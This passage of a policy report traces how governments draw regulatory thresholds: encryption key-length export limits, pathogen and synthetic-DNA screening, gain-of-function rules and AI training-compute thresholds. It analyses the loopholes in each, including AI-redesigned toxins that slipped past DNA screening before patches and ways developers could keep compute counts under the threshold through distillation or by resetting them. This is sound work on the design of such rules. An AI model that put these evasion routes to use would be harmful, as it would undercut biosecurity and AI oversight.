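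Three months later, the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, lifted controls on all encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. An American envoy had been pressing other governments to adopt a common approach, which would also stop foreign companies from selling products that American companies could not. The 64-bit limit tightened the rules for members that had left mass-market software uncontrolled. The United States had proposed the same limit in 1995 for products whose keys were held in escrow.

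In September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift nearly all restrictions on retail encryption, whatever the key length. Rules issued in January 2000 let companies export encryption to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers, though a few prohibitions remained (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History*). The Wassenaar members dropped their 64-bit ceiling for mass-market products that December.

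### How long each limit kept its meaning

Customers can tolerate an export limit as long as the longest permitted key still keeps out criminals and competitors. A series of public demonstrations showed how soon the permitted keys became too short to do that. RSA Data Security, which sold encryption and wanted looser rules, offered prizes for most of these demonstrations.

| Date | Key | Who found it, and with what | Time | Limit for ordinary US exports |
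|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez in France, with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | 40 bits |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with one $83,000 computer | 8 days | 40 bits |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a graduate student, with 250 idle workstations | 3.5 hours | 56 bits, with a key-recovery plan |
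| February 1997 | 48 bits | A Swiss-based group, with 3,500 computers | 13 days | 56 bits, with a plan |
| Mid-1997 | 56 bits | Rocke Verser's team, with computers linked over the internet | 96 days | 56 bits, with a plan |
| February 1998 | 56 bits | Distributed.net, with tens of thousands of volunteers' computers | About 40 days | 56 bits, with a plan |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The Electronic Frontier Foundation, with one machine that cost under $250,000 | 56 hours | 56 bits, with a plan |

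The 40-bit limit remained meaningful for three years, from 1992 until Doligez's search in 1995. The message Doligez decoded was a made-up order to the online shop of Netscape, then a leading maker of web browsers. The government kept the limit for more than a year afterward. Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, then announced a search that had taken three and a half hours and needed only equipment that many students could use. The message Goldberg decoded read "This is why you should use a longer key", as The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US* reported. Farber (1997), in *Swiss-based Ph.D. Student Solves 48-bit Key*, recorded that the 48-bit key was broken two weeks later.

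The 56-bit limit took effect at the end of 1996, and about six months later someone publicly found a key. Defenders of DES could still argue that this took an enormous network of computers, so the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine to answer them. It tried 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after about a quarter of the possibilities. An average search would have taken nearly five days. Most of the money went on one-time research and design, according to Rambus' *DES Key Search*, so a second machine would have been much cheaper. When the government dropped the key-recovery condition two months later, a small charity could already break the encryption this freed for export. In January 1999 the same machine, working with nearly 100,000 personal computers, found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

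Expert forecasts of DES's strength had erred in both directions. In 1996 the National Research Council judged that DES was likely to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only very well-funded organisations could keep up an attack on it. That judgment held for about two years. The cryptographers had expected $300,000 of custom chips to find a DES key in three hours on average, but EFF's somewhat cheaper machine took about five days, nearly 40 times as long. Their conclusion still held, because five days is also too short to protect a trade secret.

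The 64-bit limit held up better. A machine like EFF's would have needed 256 times as long to find a 64-bit key, or a little over three years on average. Volunteers did not publicly find one until July 2002, after a search of nearly five years. By then the Wassenaar members had dropped the limit.

Raising the limit steadily would not have made up for setting it too low at the start. Adding one bit every 18 months, in line with the growth of computing power, would have brought the 40-bit limit of 1992 only to 44 bits by 1998. Attackers also pooled idle machines and used specialised chips rather than waiting for faster office computers. Blaze and colleagues had priced one chip, which tested keys 1,000 times faster than a personal computer, at about a tenth of the computer's cost.

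### What the controls delayed, and for whom

The government wanted exported keys to be short, so these demonstrations did not show that the controls had failed at their main purpose. According to the National Research Council, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let officials see what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less. The fair test of the policy is therefore how long it delayed the spread of strong encryption.

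The export limits probably slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. American companies accounted for more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary programs such as word processors. Customers who wanted a good general-purpose product usually bought an American one and accepted its weak encryption. Much of the world's intercepted traffic remained unencrypted. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad but could not say by how much, because few people in the United States used encryption either.

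The export limits mainly delayed ordinary businesses and governments without their own experts. Major powers designed their own ciphers and did not need American products, and a determined group could download strong encryption from the internet. Delaying ordinary users still had some value for intelligence agencies, because they search large volumes of ordinary traffic to find the messages that matter, and even weak encryption makes that harder if everyone uses it.

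This helps explain why the two sides could not settle on a number. The cryptographers estimated that a 70-bit key would have protected a company against any private attacker they considered, but that an agency with $300 million could have found such a key in a little over two days. Two days per key would be acceptable for one important target but far too slow for sorting through millions of messages.

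A classified 1992 FBI report, quoted by Jarvis and Martin in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, warned that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for criminals. Officials denied that the rules were severely restricting trade. In the 1998 fiscal year, the Commerce Department received 1,753 applications to export encryption, approved 1,575 and denied only 13. These figures understate the rules' effect, because companies had told the National Research Council that they did not apply when officials had informally told them they would be refused.

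Foreign supply gradually weakened the government's case. By 1997 a survey had found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries and 963 American ones. *Encryption* said in response that American products were generally better, but conceded that few customers checked and that some foreign companies used the US controls in their advertising. Estimates of lost sales are much less reliable. One study cited by Kehl and colleagues projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, but the National Research Council had been unable to estimate even the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100.

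### Weak versions at home and twenty years later

The limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened the encryption Americans used. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and offered a 40-bit version for download, because foreigners could download it too. Because downloading was more convenient, far more Americans had the weak version. Microsoft shipped one of its Windows systems worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often would not. Many companies found it cheaper to make a single weak product than to support two.

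The rules were also too broad in other ways. The government controlled some programs that contained no encryption because they were built so that customers could add it. Products that only checked a user's identity were supposed to be exempt, but one company told the National Research Council that it had removed even those checks from a product because it feared the export process.

The 1992 agreement also set a 512-bit limit for public-key encryption, which programs use to exchange the shorter keys that scramble messages. Public-key methods need much longer keys because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts against them. Software makers built "export-grade" modes to comply. After 2000 they had no legal reason to keep these modes, but many left them in, partly because removing them can break connections with old equipment.

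In March 2015, researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK, which could make vulnerable browsers and websites fall back on 512-bit export keys. By then an attacker could break such a key within hours. The flaw affected traffic between Apple or Android devices and hundreds of thousands of websites, possibly millions. Two months later, researchers reported Logjam, a similar weakness involving another public-key method. Kehl and colleagues attribute both flaws directly to the decision to split products into domestic and export grades. Programming errors and neglect also played a part, but the export mode existed because the rules called for it, and it remained in products after the threshold was repealed.

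### A book, a disk and a court case

Software raised a further difficulty, because an encryption program is also a text. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contains working programs in print. The department said the book could be exported freely, but later ruled that a disk containing the same programs was a defence article and needed a licence. John Gilmore, a co-founder of EFF, described "a whole continuum" from a book about cryptography, through a printed program and the same program on a disk, to a machine that only encodes. An author had a full right to publish at one end and no right to export at the other. Gilmore thought the government benefited from leaving the dividing point vague, because people who did have the right were afraid to use it.

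Philip Zimmermann's encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) tested the same boundary. It was free, used keys far longer than 40 bits, and spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. US Customs opened a criminal investigation in 1993, which prosecutors dropped in 1996 without explanation. In 1995, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned printed copies of a newer version and rebuilt the program without anyone exporting a disk. EFF published the design of its DES machine on paper for the same reason, and a research group in Belgium scanned in the code, as COSIC's *EFF DES Cracker Source Code* explains.

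Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the government allowed exports of one-way hash functions, which are used to detect changes in data, and wrote a short program called Snuffle that turned such a function into encryption. When officials would not let him publish it freely, he sued. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and later that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a demand for official permission before publication. After President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, Patel ruled that the department's rules were unconstitutional too.

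An appeals panel agreed with Patel in May 1999, but the court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The new export rules arrived first, and the rehearing never took place. Karn had lost before another judge, who treated the matter as a political question, so the cases left no settled national rule. Jarvis and Martin, who interviewed about a dozen people from government, industry and campaign groups, argue that companies' fears for their global sales did most to end the wider key-recovery policy.

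### What the rules still control

The 56-bit limit remains in the Wassenaar list and in the US rules based on it. A product that encrypts data with a longer key is controlled, and for the most familiar public-key methods the limit is still 512 bits. Practically every modern product exceeds both limits, so they no longer do much to distinguish one product from another.

Exemptions now determine which encryption exports need an individual licence. Companies can send mass-market products and most other commercial ones to most countries without one, although some must first submit the product for classification or file an annual report. They still need licences for embargoed countries and for certain sales to foreign governments, such as sales of high-capacity network equipment. These remaining restrictions depend on who the buyer is and what the product does. The threshold that once restricted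 sales now mostly triggers paperwork, so an out-of-date number does less damage.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added a control with no numerical limit. Companies had been selling governments tools for breaking into phones and computers, and some buyers had used them against journalists and dissidents. The new entry defined "intrusion software" by technique, as software specially designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's defences that also either extracted or altered data or made a program run instructions from outside. The drafters left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, hoping to spare people who had it on their computers or studied it. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating it, and the technology for developing it.

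People who defend computers do much of the same work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a program to prove it is real, and explaining that program to a manufacturer in another country could count as exporting the technology for developing intrusion software. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the entry, and security companies and researchers sent hundreds of comments. They objected that they might need licences to report a dangerous flaw, or to discuss one with their own staff abroad. The department did not adopt the proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate the entry.

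In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks, and they narrowed the part about operating intrusion software to tools for commanding and controlling it. The exemptions depend on the purpose of the exchange because attackers and defenders use the same techniques. US rules based on the narrower entry took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members first agreed to control the tools.

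## Deciding what resembles a controlled item: pathogens and synthetic DNA

Regulators can base an encryption rule on the number of bits in a key, but biologists have no comparable measure of how dangerous an organism is. Governments have instead defined dangerous organisms in four ways, all of which the United States has tried: by name, by genetic similarity to a known pathogen, by what particular genes do, and by the kind of experiment that might make an organism more dangerous.

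### The select agent list

In 1995 an alleged white supremacist in the United States obtained three vials of inactivated plague bacteria. Prosecutors could charge the buyer only with mail fraud, because possessing the bacteria was not a crime. The following year Congress told health officials to list dangerous pathogens and toxins and to regulate their transfer. After anthrax sent through the post killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession. The listed items are called select agents, and there were 82 when the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) examined the system. A laboratory that wants to work with one must register, restrict access and send its staff for FBI background checks. Violators can face up to ten years in prison.

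By law, officials consider how badly an agent harms people, how contagious it is and whether treatments exist, along with anything else they think relevant. In practice, they have also considered public alarm, economic damage and secret intelligence. The committee therefore described select agent status as a policy designation rather than a scientific one. It found no precise criteria for adding an agent to the list, which also made it hard to justify removing one.

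The Chemical Weapons Convention relies heavily on quantity, which is nearly useless for controlling pathogens. Bacteria multiply, so a laboratory can grow a large culture from a trace, and an inspector learns little by counting vials.

The list covers only known dangers, and the National Research Council committee thought this was appropriate. Controls slow research, including urgent research, which is partly why officials left the SARS virus off the list in early 2004. A study the committee cited found that select agent rules had raised the cost of each published research paper two- to fivefold. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 separately bans new organisms made as weapons, because it prohibits biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. US criminal law contains a similar test. The convention has a general purpose criterion like the one for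 chemicals, but no schedules or inspectorate.

### When a species name stops being precise

Controlling pathogens by name works well when they are physical cultures passed between registered laboratories, because each culture is labelled. It works less well once companies can make DNA to order. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides and usually written as letters, and an organism's genome is its complete genetic sequence. Scientists have built working viruses from synthetic genomes since 2002. A company that receives an order sees only the letters and must decide whether they count as a listed organism.

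No species has one fixed genetic sequence, because samples from nature vary and researchers alter them further. Changing a single letter can make a virus harmless, while many changes elsewhere may have no effect. When officials proposed listing the SARS virus after all, the committee pointed out that a researcher might have scores of altered strains, none identical to the original. Registering them all could waste a lot of money, but a researcher who registered none could be prosecuted.

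Official guidance reprinted by the National Research Council explains that the rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but generally exempt fragments. So a supplier needs to know whether a sequence is complete and whether it can produce an infectious virus, and only an experiment can settle the second question.

### The 85% test for smallpox

In 2004 Congress included a numerical threshold in its definition of a controlled virus. Section 175c of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, to produce or possess variola virus, which causes smallpox, without authority from the health secretary. The statute defines variola as any virus that can cause human smallpox, or any derivative of variola major, the deadlier of its two forms, that contains "more than 85 percent of the gene sequence" of either form.

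That phrase could mean any fragment with more than 158,100 of the roughly 186,000 letters in variola's genome, or a complete genome that matches variola at more than 85% of positions, which allows almost 27,900 differences. The committee distinguished content (how much of the organism is present) from distance (how closely each part matches), and it traced much of the confusion to mixing them up.

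If the test measures how similar two sequences are, a threshold of 85% is far too loose. The National Academies reported that two smallpox strains, collected in India and Bangladesh, were 99.2% identical. Several related viruses have proteins that are about 96% identical to variola's. The statute banned vaccinia, the relative of variola used live in smallpox vaccine, under this reading.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, urged repeal in December 2006. It argued that scientists could not meaningfully define an organism by similarity alone, and that the wording might make it a crime to develop smallpox vaccine. It added that other criminal laws already covered the misuse of variola.

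Congress left the section in place, but Justice Department lawyers narrowed it in *Scope of the Definition of "Variola Virus"* (2008). They concluded that a "derivative" is something people have made from variola major or its components, so vaccinia and cowpox are outside the definition, whatever percentage they share with smallpox. The lawyers relied partly on a purpose clause in the same Act, which was aimed at weapons with "no legitimate private use". Stating a rule's purpose in its text, as LawAI recommends, helped to correct a bad proxy here.

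The opinion removed most of the danger to vaccine researchers by making a virus's origin decisive, but a DNA supplier can't determine origin from a sequence. The 85% figure was still in the Code in September 2025.

### Classifying a sequence without predicting its danger

The advisory board had also asked whether the government could replace the list with a system that predicted danger from a sequence, and the National Research Council committee concluded that it could not. Predicting what a single protein does is hard, predicting how a set of proteins works together is harder, and predicting how a whole organism behaves in a dish is harder still. Whether an organism causes disease also depends on its host and surroundings. A microbe may be deadly but spread poorly, or spread easily but cause only mild illness, so there is no single property to predict. The committee wrote that "biology is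 not binary" and considered experience with an agent the only reliable guide to its danger.

A law that can send people to prison needs more certainty than a probable risk, and the committee thought predictions of whether a genome is dangerous might not be that certain for decades, or even a century. It also opposed a research programme on the problem, because anyone who could make such predictions could also design a dangerous genome.

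Some of the committee's premises are weaker than they were in 2010, including its assumption that new organisms would be rearrangements of known parts. Scientists had designed only a handful of proteins from scratch by then, and AI has since made protein design routine. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported using AI to write working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses do not have to evade a human immune system or spread between people, so the result does not give regulators a way to predict disease from a sequence.

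The committee instead proposed classification, which means deciding only whether a new sequence is close enough to a known organism to share its name. For each select agent, experts would list the genes thought necessary for an infectious organism. A genome would count as complete if it had every gene on the list and as a fragment if it lacked any. The list would not have to include every necessary gene. If an organism needs 20 genes and scientists know of only ten, those ten can still serve as a legal definition.

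Software would then compare each part with known versions from the select agent and from its harmless relatives. It would assign the part to the closest group, but only if the part fell within the range of variation already seen in that group. Suppose all known versions of a select agent's gene are more than 95% identical to one another, and a newly found gene is 30% identical to them and 20% identical to the nearest harmless relative's version. A simple best-match search would assign the new gene to the select agent. The committee's method would classify it as novel because it is far outside the known range, and the organism would stay unregulated until someone had evidence that it was dangerous.

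No single percentage of similarity would work for every gene, since some genes change much faster than others. Experts would have to set each boundary according to which similar sequences existed. They might draw it tightly around a vaccine strain and more loosely around a pathogen with no close harmless relatives. The committee acknowledged that all these boundaries would be arbitrary.

They would also cover many more sequences than there are chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention's families. Changing ten letters of the variola genome can produce about 8 × 10^50 sequences. Most would not work as viruses, but labelling them as controlled does no harm because nobody would want to make them. The harmful errors are labelling a vaccine as controlled and missing a plausible variant.

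In some cases the method would work poorly or fail. Highly dangerous strains of bird flu differ from milder ones by small changes that have evolved several times, so the dangerous strains do not form a single distinct group. The agent of mad cow disease is a misfolded protein with the same sequence as the healthy one, so no sequence test can tell them apart.

Covering all 82 agents would have required 82 parts lists, several thousand gene profiles and a small full-time staff. The committee suggested updating the system about every two years. If the boundaries changed more often, a laboratory might not have time to meet the security rules before the next change.

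The committee also considered a standard that would cover any genome a "reasonable" person would expect to be complete and closer to a select agent than to anything else. This would be simpler, and the committee thought it better than a fixed percentage. But suppliers would still be uncertain about close cases, and some might refuse every order that resembled a select agent. The committee recommended that the government clearly define the boundary around each name and weigh a classification system against its cost, but it did not recommend building such a system.

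Another drawback of a bright line is that people can see where it is and stay just outside it. To address this, the committee proposed a second, non-binding tier. Sequences that were not select agents but might contribute to harm would go into a shared database, and experts would mark some of them with a "yellow flag". When an order matched a flagged sequence, the supplier might contact the customer, ask about the work and keep a record. Researchers would add evidence as they found it, and the experts could remove a flag, keep it or propose the organism for the select agent list.

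The yellow flag was meant both to make weapons harder to obtain without detection and to warn well-meaning scientists who might create something hazardous by accident, which the committee thought much more likely. Because a flag carried no penalty, it could cover more sequences and change more quickly than a criminal law. The committee expected that if prediction improved, it would be useful for yellow flags first, since a probability of harm is enough reason to ask a customer a question.

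### Screening DNA orders

DNA suppliers were already doing something similar. Many check what a customer has ordered and whether they have a legitimate use for it. Software compares the order with a database, and staff review the matches. In draft guidance in 2009, the federal government asked companies to look for any stretch of 200 nucleotides that was closer to a select agent's sequence than to any other. Both the guidance and the code of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, were voluntary.

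In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened. It kept the 200-nucleotide screening window at first and was to shrink it to 50 in October 2026.

A shorter window catches smaller pieces of a dangerous gene but gives the software less sequence to compare. Three nucleotides specify one amino acid, the building block of proteins, so a 200-nucleotide stretch describes about 66 amino acids and a 50-nucleotide stretch about 16. Related organisms share many short passages, so a match of 16 amino acids may be little help in identifying which organism a gene came from. Suppliers can expect more false alarms, which take up staff time.

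The window sets how much DNA to compare, but suppliers must also know what to compare it with. The first screening lists named organisms. The 2024 framework was to add a test of function in October 2026, when a "sequence of concern" would include any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even one from an unregulated organism. Published experiments on that sequence, or on one that closely resembled it, would have to support the link.

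*The Case for Limiting 'Sequences of Concern'*, by Godbold, Ternus and colleagues, shows why a sequence's function matters more for bacteria than for viruses. Of the COVID-19 virus's 27 proteins, 24 directly exploit the host, so nearly any piece of its genome deserves attention. The anthrax bacterium has about 5,700 genes, but fewer than two dozen have a documented role in causing disease, so a rule that flagged every anthrax gene would mostly flag genes for ordinary cell maintenance.

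Genes with unknown functions, an estimated 40% to 60% of predicted genes, are harder to classify. Godbold and colleagues argue that suppliers should treat them as harmless unless they come from a virus, because the supplier has no grounds to question the customer. This would keep the work manageable but miss dangers that nobody has studied yet. For example, about 300 genes help the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease manipulate its host, and scientists know the function of fewer than half of them.

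The same paper's data show another limit of a functional test. Using a curated set of harmful sequences, the researchers found an average of 19.1 per genome in anthrax and 17.1 in *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a close relative that farmers use as an insecticide. Counting these sequences would barely distinguish the two species. A supplier would need to know which ones were present and what the customer planned to do with them.

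Godbold and colleagues want governments to maintain a standard list of harmful sequences, but recognise that it could also help someone looking for such sequences. Western governments faced the same problem when they kept Novichoks out of the chemical schedules.

In Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days. The October 2026 dates for the shorter window and the functional test therefore depended on a framework the government had already decided to rewrite.

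Later in 2025, a study in *Science* tested whether sequence resemblance was still a dependable proxy for function. In a project led by Microsoft, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used AI design software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins. The variants had different sequences but might keep the same function. Four screening programs were good at recognising the natural proteins but much less reliable with the redesigned ones.

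The researchers alerted suppliers and software developers before publishing, and the developers patched their programs. The patched programs detected an average of about 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so these figures do not show how many variants would have been toxic.

Screening uses a protein's resemblance to known proteins to judge what it does, but AI can design a protein that works like a known one without closely resembling it. Developers could respond within months because they controlled the software that set the boundary. If the boundary had been a percentage in a criminal statute, like the smallpox test, Congress would have had to change it.

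### Rules based on experiments

A list of organisms or sequences cannot cover something nobody has made. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding an ordinary mouse gene to mousepox unexpectedly made the virus far deadlier to mice. In 2011 two teams modified bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which led to a long dispute over whether journals should publish the details. The US government responded in 2012 with a policy on experiments.

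The 2012 policy applied to research on 15 named pathogens and toxins, and only if the research could reasonably be expected to have one of seven outcomes. These were making an agent more harmful, weakening immunity or a vaccine against it, helping it resist treatment or escape detection, making it more stable or easier to spread, changing which hosts it infects, making a host population more susceptible, and recreating an extinct agent. Research that met both conditions went to a review, which could require a plan to reduce the risk.

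A policy issued in 2024 covered more organisms and took effect on 6 May 2025, the day after Trump signed an order to replace it. The order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined using almost the same seven outcomes as the 2012 policy. It also called for a new policy within 120 days, but the White House did not approve one until 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

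| Policy | Organisms covered | Outcomes covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed agents and toxins | Seven | Review and a plan to reduce risk |
| 2024 | All select agents and some other dangerous pathogens | Nine | Review and a plan to reduce risk |
| 2024, stricter tier | Pathogens that could cause a pandemic, or that research might make capable of it | Four | Additional federal review before funding |
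| July 2026 | Apparently any biological agent | Seven | No federal funding |

The government is using the seven outcomes again, but now to decide which research it will not fund. In 2012 it used them to select projects for review, and only from work on a short list of organisms. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research. Without the list, over-inclusion is more likely, and it is also more harmful because the result is now a loss of funding rather than a review.

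The pause that followed the 2025 order gave some indication of what research could be lost. About 40 projects were to remain suspended under the new policy, and roughly half concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on Huxiu, a Chinese news site. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the other projects were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

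The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) justifies the ban on the ground that, in some clear cases, the possible benefits do not outweigh the risks. Losing some tuberculosis research may be acceptable if a single accident could start a pandemic. But the definition reaches well beyond clear cases. It covers research that enhances a biological agent's properties "in ways that make it more dangerous", as Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* summarises it. Scientists must judge this before they do the experiment, which requires something close to the prediction that the committee of 2010 thought infeasible.

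Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict. A federal board will review proposals that might fall under the ban, which should settle some of the doubtful cases. Researchers who break the rules risk losing their federal funding and being barred from new life-science grants for up to five years, so many may avoid borderline work without asking the board. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would hamper responses to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy does exempt the development of essential medical products.

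The 2026 policy has replaced the 2024 one, and the government scheduled its implementation for mid-November. It applies only to federally supported research. Private laboratories must still obey the select agent rules, and a working group will consider how to cover them. NIH (2026), the main federal funder of medical research, has proposed extending its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biological hazards. It took comments on the draft until 19 October.

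Using AI does not by itself bring biological research under the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene officials from several agencies to monitor biological research that uses AI, including research done entirely on computers.

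## Setting a training-compute threshold for AI

Like the 2026 biology policy, a rule against dangerous AI models would require people to judge a result in advance, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Most drafters have therefore set their thresholds in training compute, which a developer can estimate beforehand.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives several reasons for basing a threshold on training compute. No developer can train a model without compute, the amount used does not depend on anyone's opinion of the model, and outsiders can check it afterward. Training the most advanced models also costs millions of dollars, so a threshold at that level spares universities and small companies. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests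 of a finished model can miss dangers nobody has thought of, whereas a compute limit takes effect before the model exists.

More compute generally makes a model better at prediction, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way testers score the answers. Compute is a worse proxy for the abilities of specialised models. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took very little compute to train compared with a leading language model, so a threshold designed for language models could easily miss a dangerous biology model.

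### Estimating a training run

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes about six operations per parameter for each token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

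DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit the formula to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, and tell developers to enter the total number of parameters. A treaty that used the formula without this restriction would overstate DeepSeek-V3's compute by a factor of 18.

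The formula also shows why a model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another model had six times as many parameters but took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP because it was trained on far less text.

Developers can instead calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they achieved. The guidelines apply this method to an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can make this estimate without seeing the model, but has to assume a utilisation.

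The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report 9.9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true total was almost 1.3 × 10^25. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25, is inside this margin.

### What a counting rule has to settle

The formula covers one training run, but developers do much more computing than that to produce a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting nearly all of it, which is more than the European Commission counts, because developers will move work into any category that a rule leaves out.

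| Work | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) | Count | Count, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Synthetic data, which a model generates for training | Count, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | Count, unless the data are open and free |
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | Leave out if they only taught the staff something | Count |
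| Training a stronger model to teach this one | Leave out | Count |
| Merging existing models | Count the training of every model merged | Count, except other developers' free open models |
| Safety tests | Leave out | Leave out if they do not also improve the model |

The Commission's entries apply to the 10^25 threshold. For its 10^23 threshold, it counts only the computing that directly updates the model's parameters.

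The most important difference concerns distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP training a "teacher" model, 10^24 using it to generate private training data, and 3 × 10^24 training a "student" on that data. The Commission would put the student at 4 × 10^24, well under its threshold, while Casper and colleagues would put it at 5.4 × 10^25. The teacher would itself exceed the threshold, but the student might be nearly as capable and much cheaper to run.

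Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which did not include training DeepSeek-R1, the model that served as its teacher. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, wants a narrower count that excludes discarded versions of a model and calculations repeated to save memory. The Commission also lets developers exclude the repeated calculations.

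The broader count also has a gap, because Casper and colleagues exempt open models that a developer gets free from others, whose training compute is often impossible to find out. A developer could publish its own half-trained model, then finish training it with the count reset to zero. To prevent this, they suggest counting any model the same developer released in the previous six months. They also want developers to submit itemised accounts that an auditor can check, and they recommend a separate threshold for cost, since a developer can save compute by paying people to write training data.

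A drafter also has to decide how to count operations at different numerical precisions, meaning the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Training with 8-bit numbers is less exact than with 16-bit numbers, but an AI chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. If a rule counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation, developers could do twice as many before reaching the threshold. The Commission counts all operations equally. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty uses the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation still counts as one and a 32-bit operation counts as two.

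### The figures in law

Existing laws use compute to decide who must report, document or test a model. None of them bans a model for exceeding a number.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as a guideline | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data | In force |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force |
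| EU, modified models | One-third of the original model's training compute | The modifier takes on a developer's duties | In force, as a guideline |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| The same order, biology models | 10^23 operations | The same reports | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Public disclosures and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
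| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The lower EU figure is meant to identify models that can do many different tasks. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP, then raised the figure after deciding that some of its small example models were academic research projects that the law should not cover. A model must also generate text, speech, images or video. Even then, the figure is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is exempt if it can only transcribe speech.

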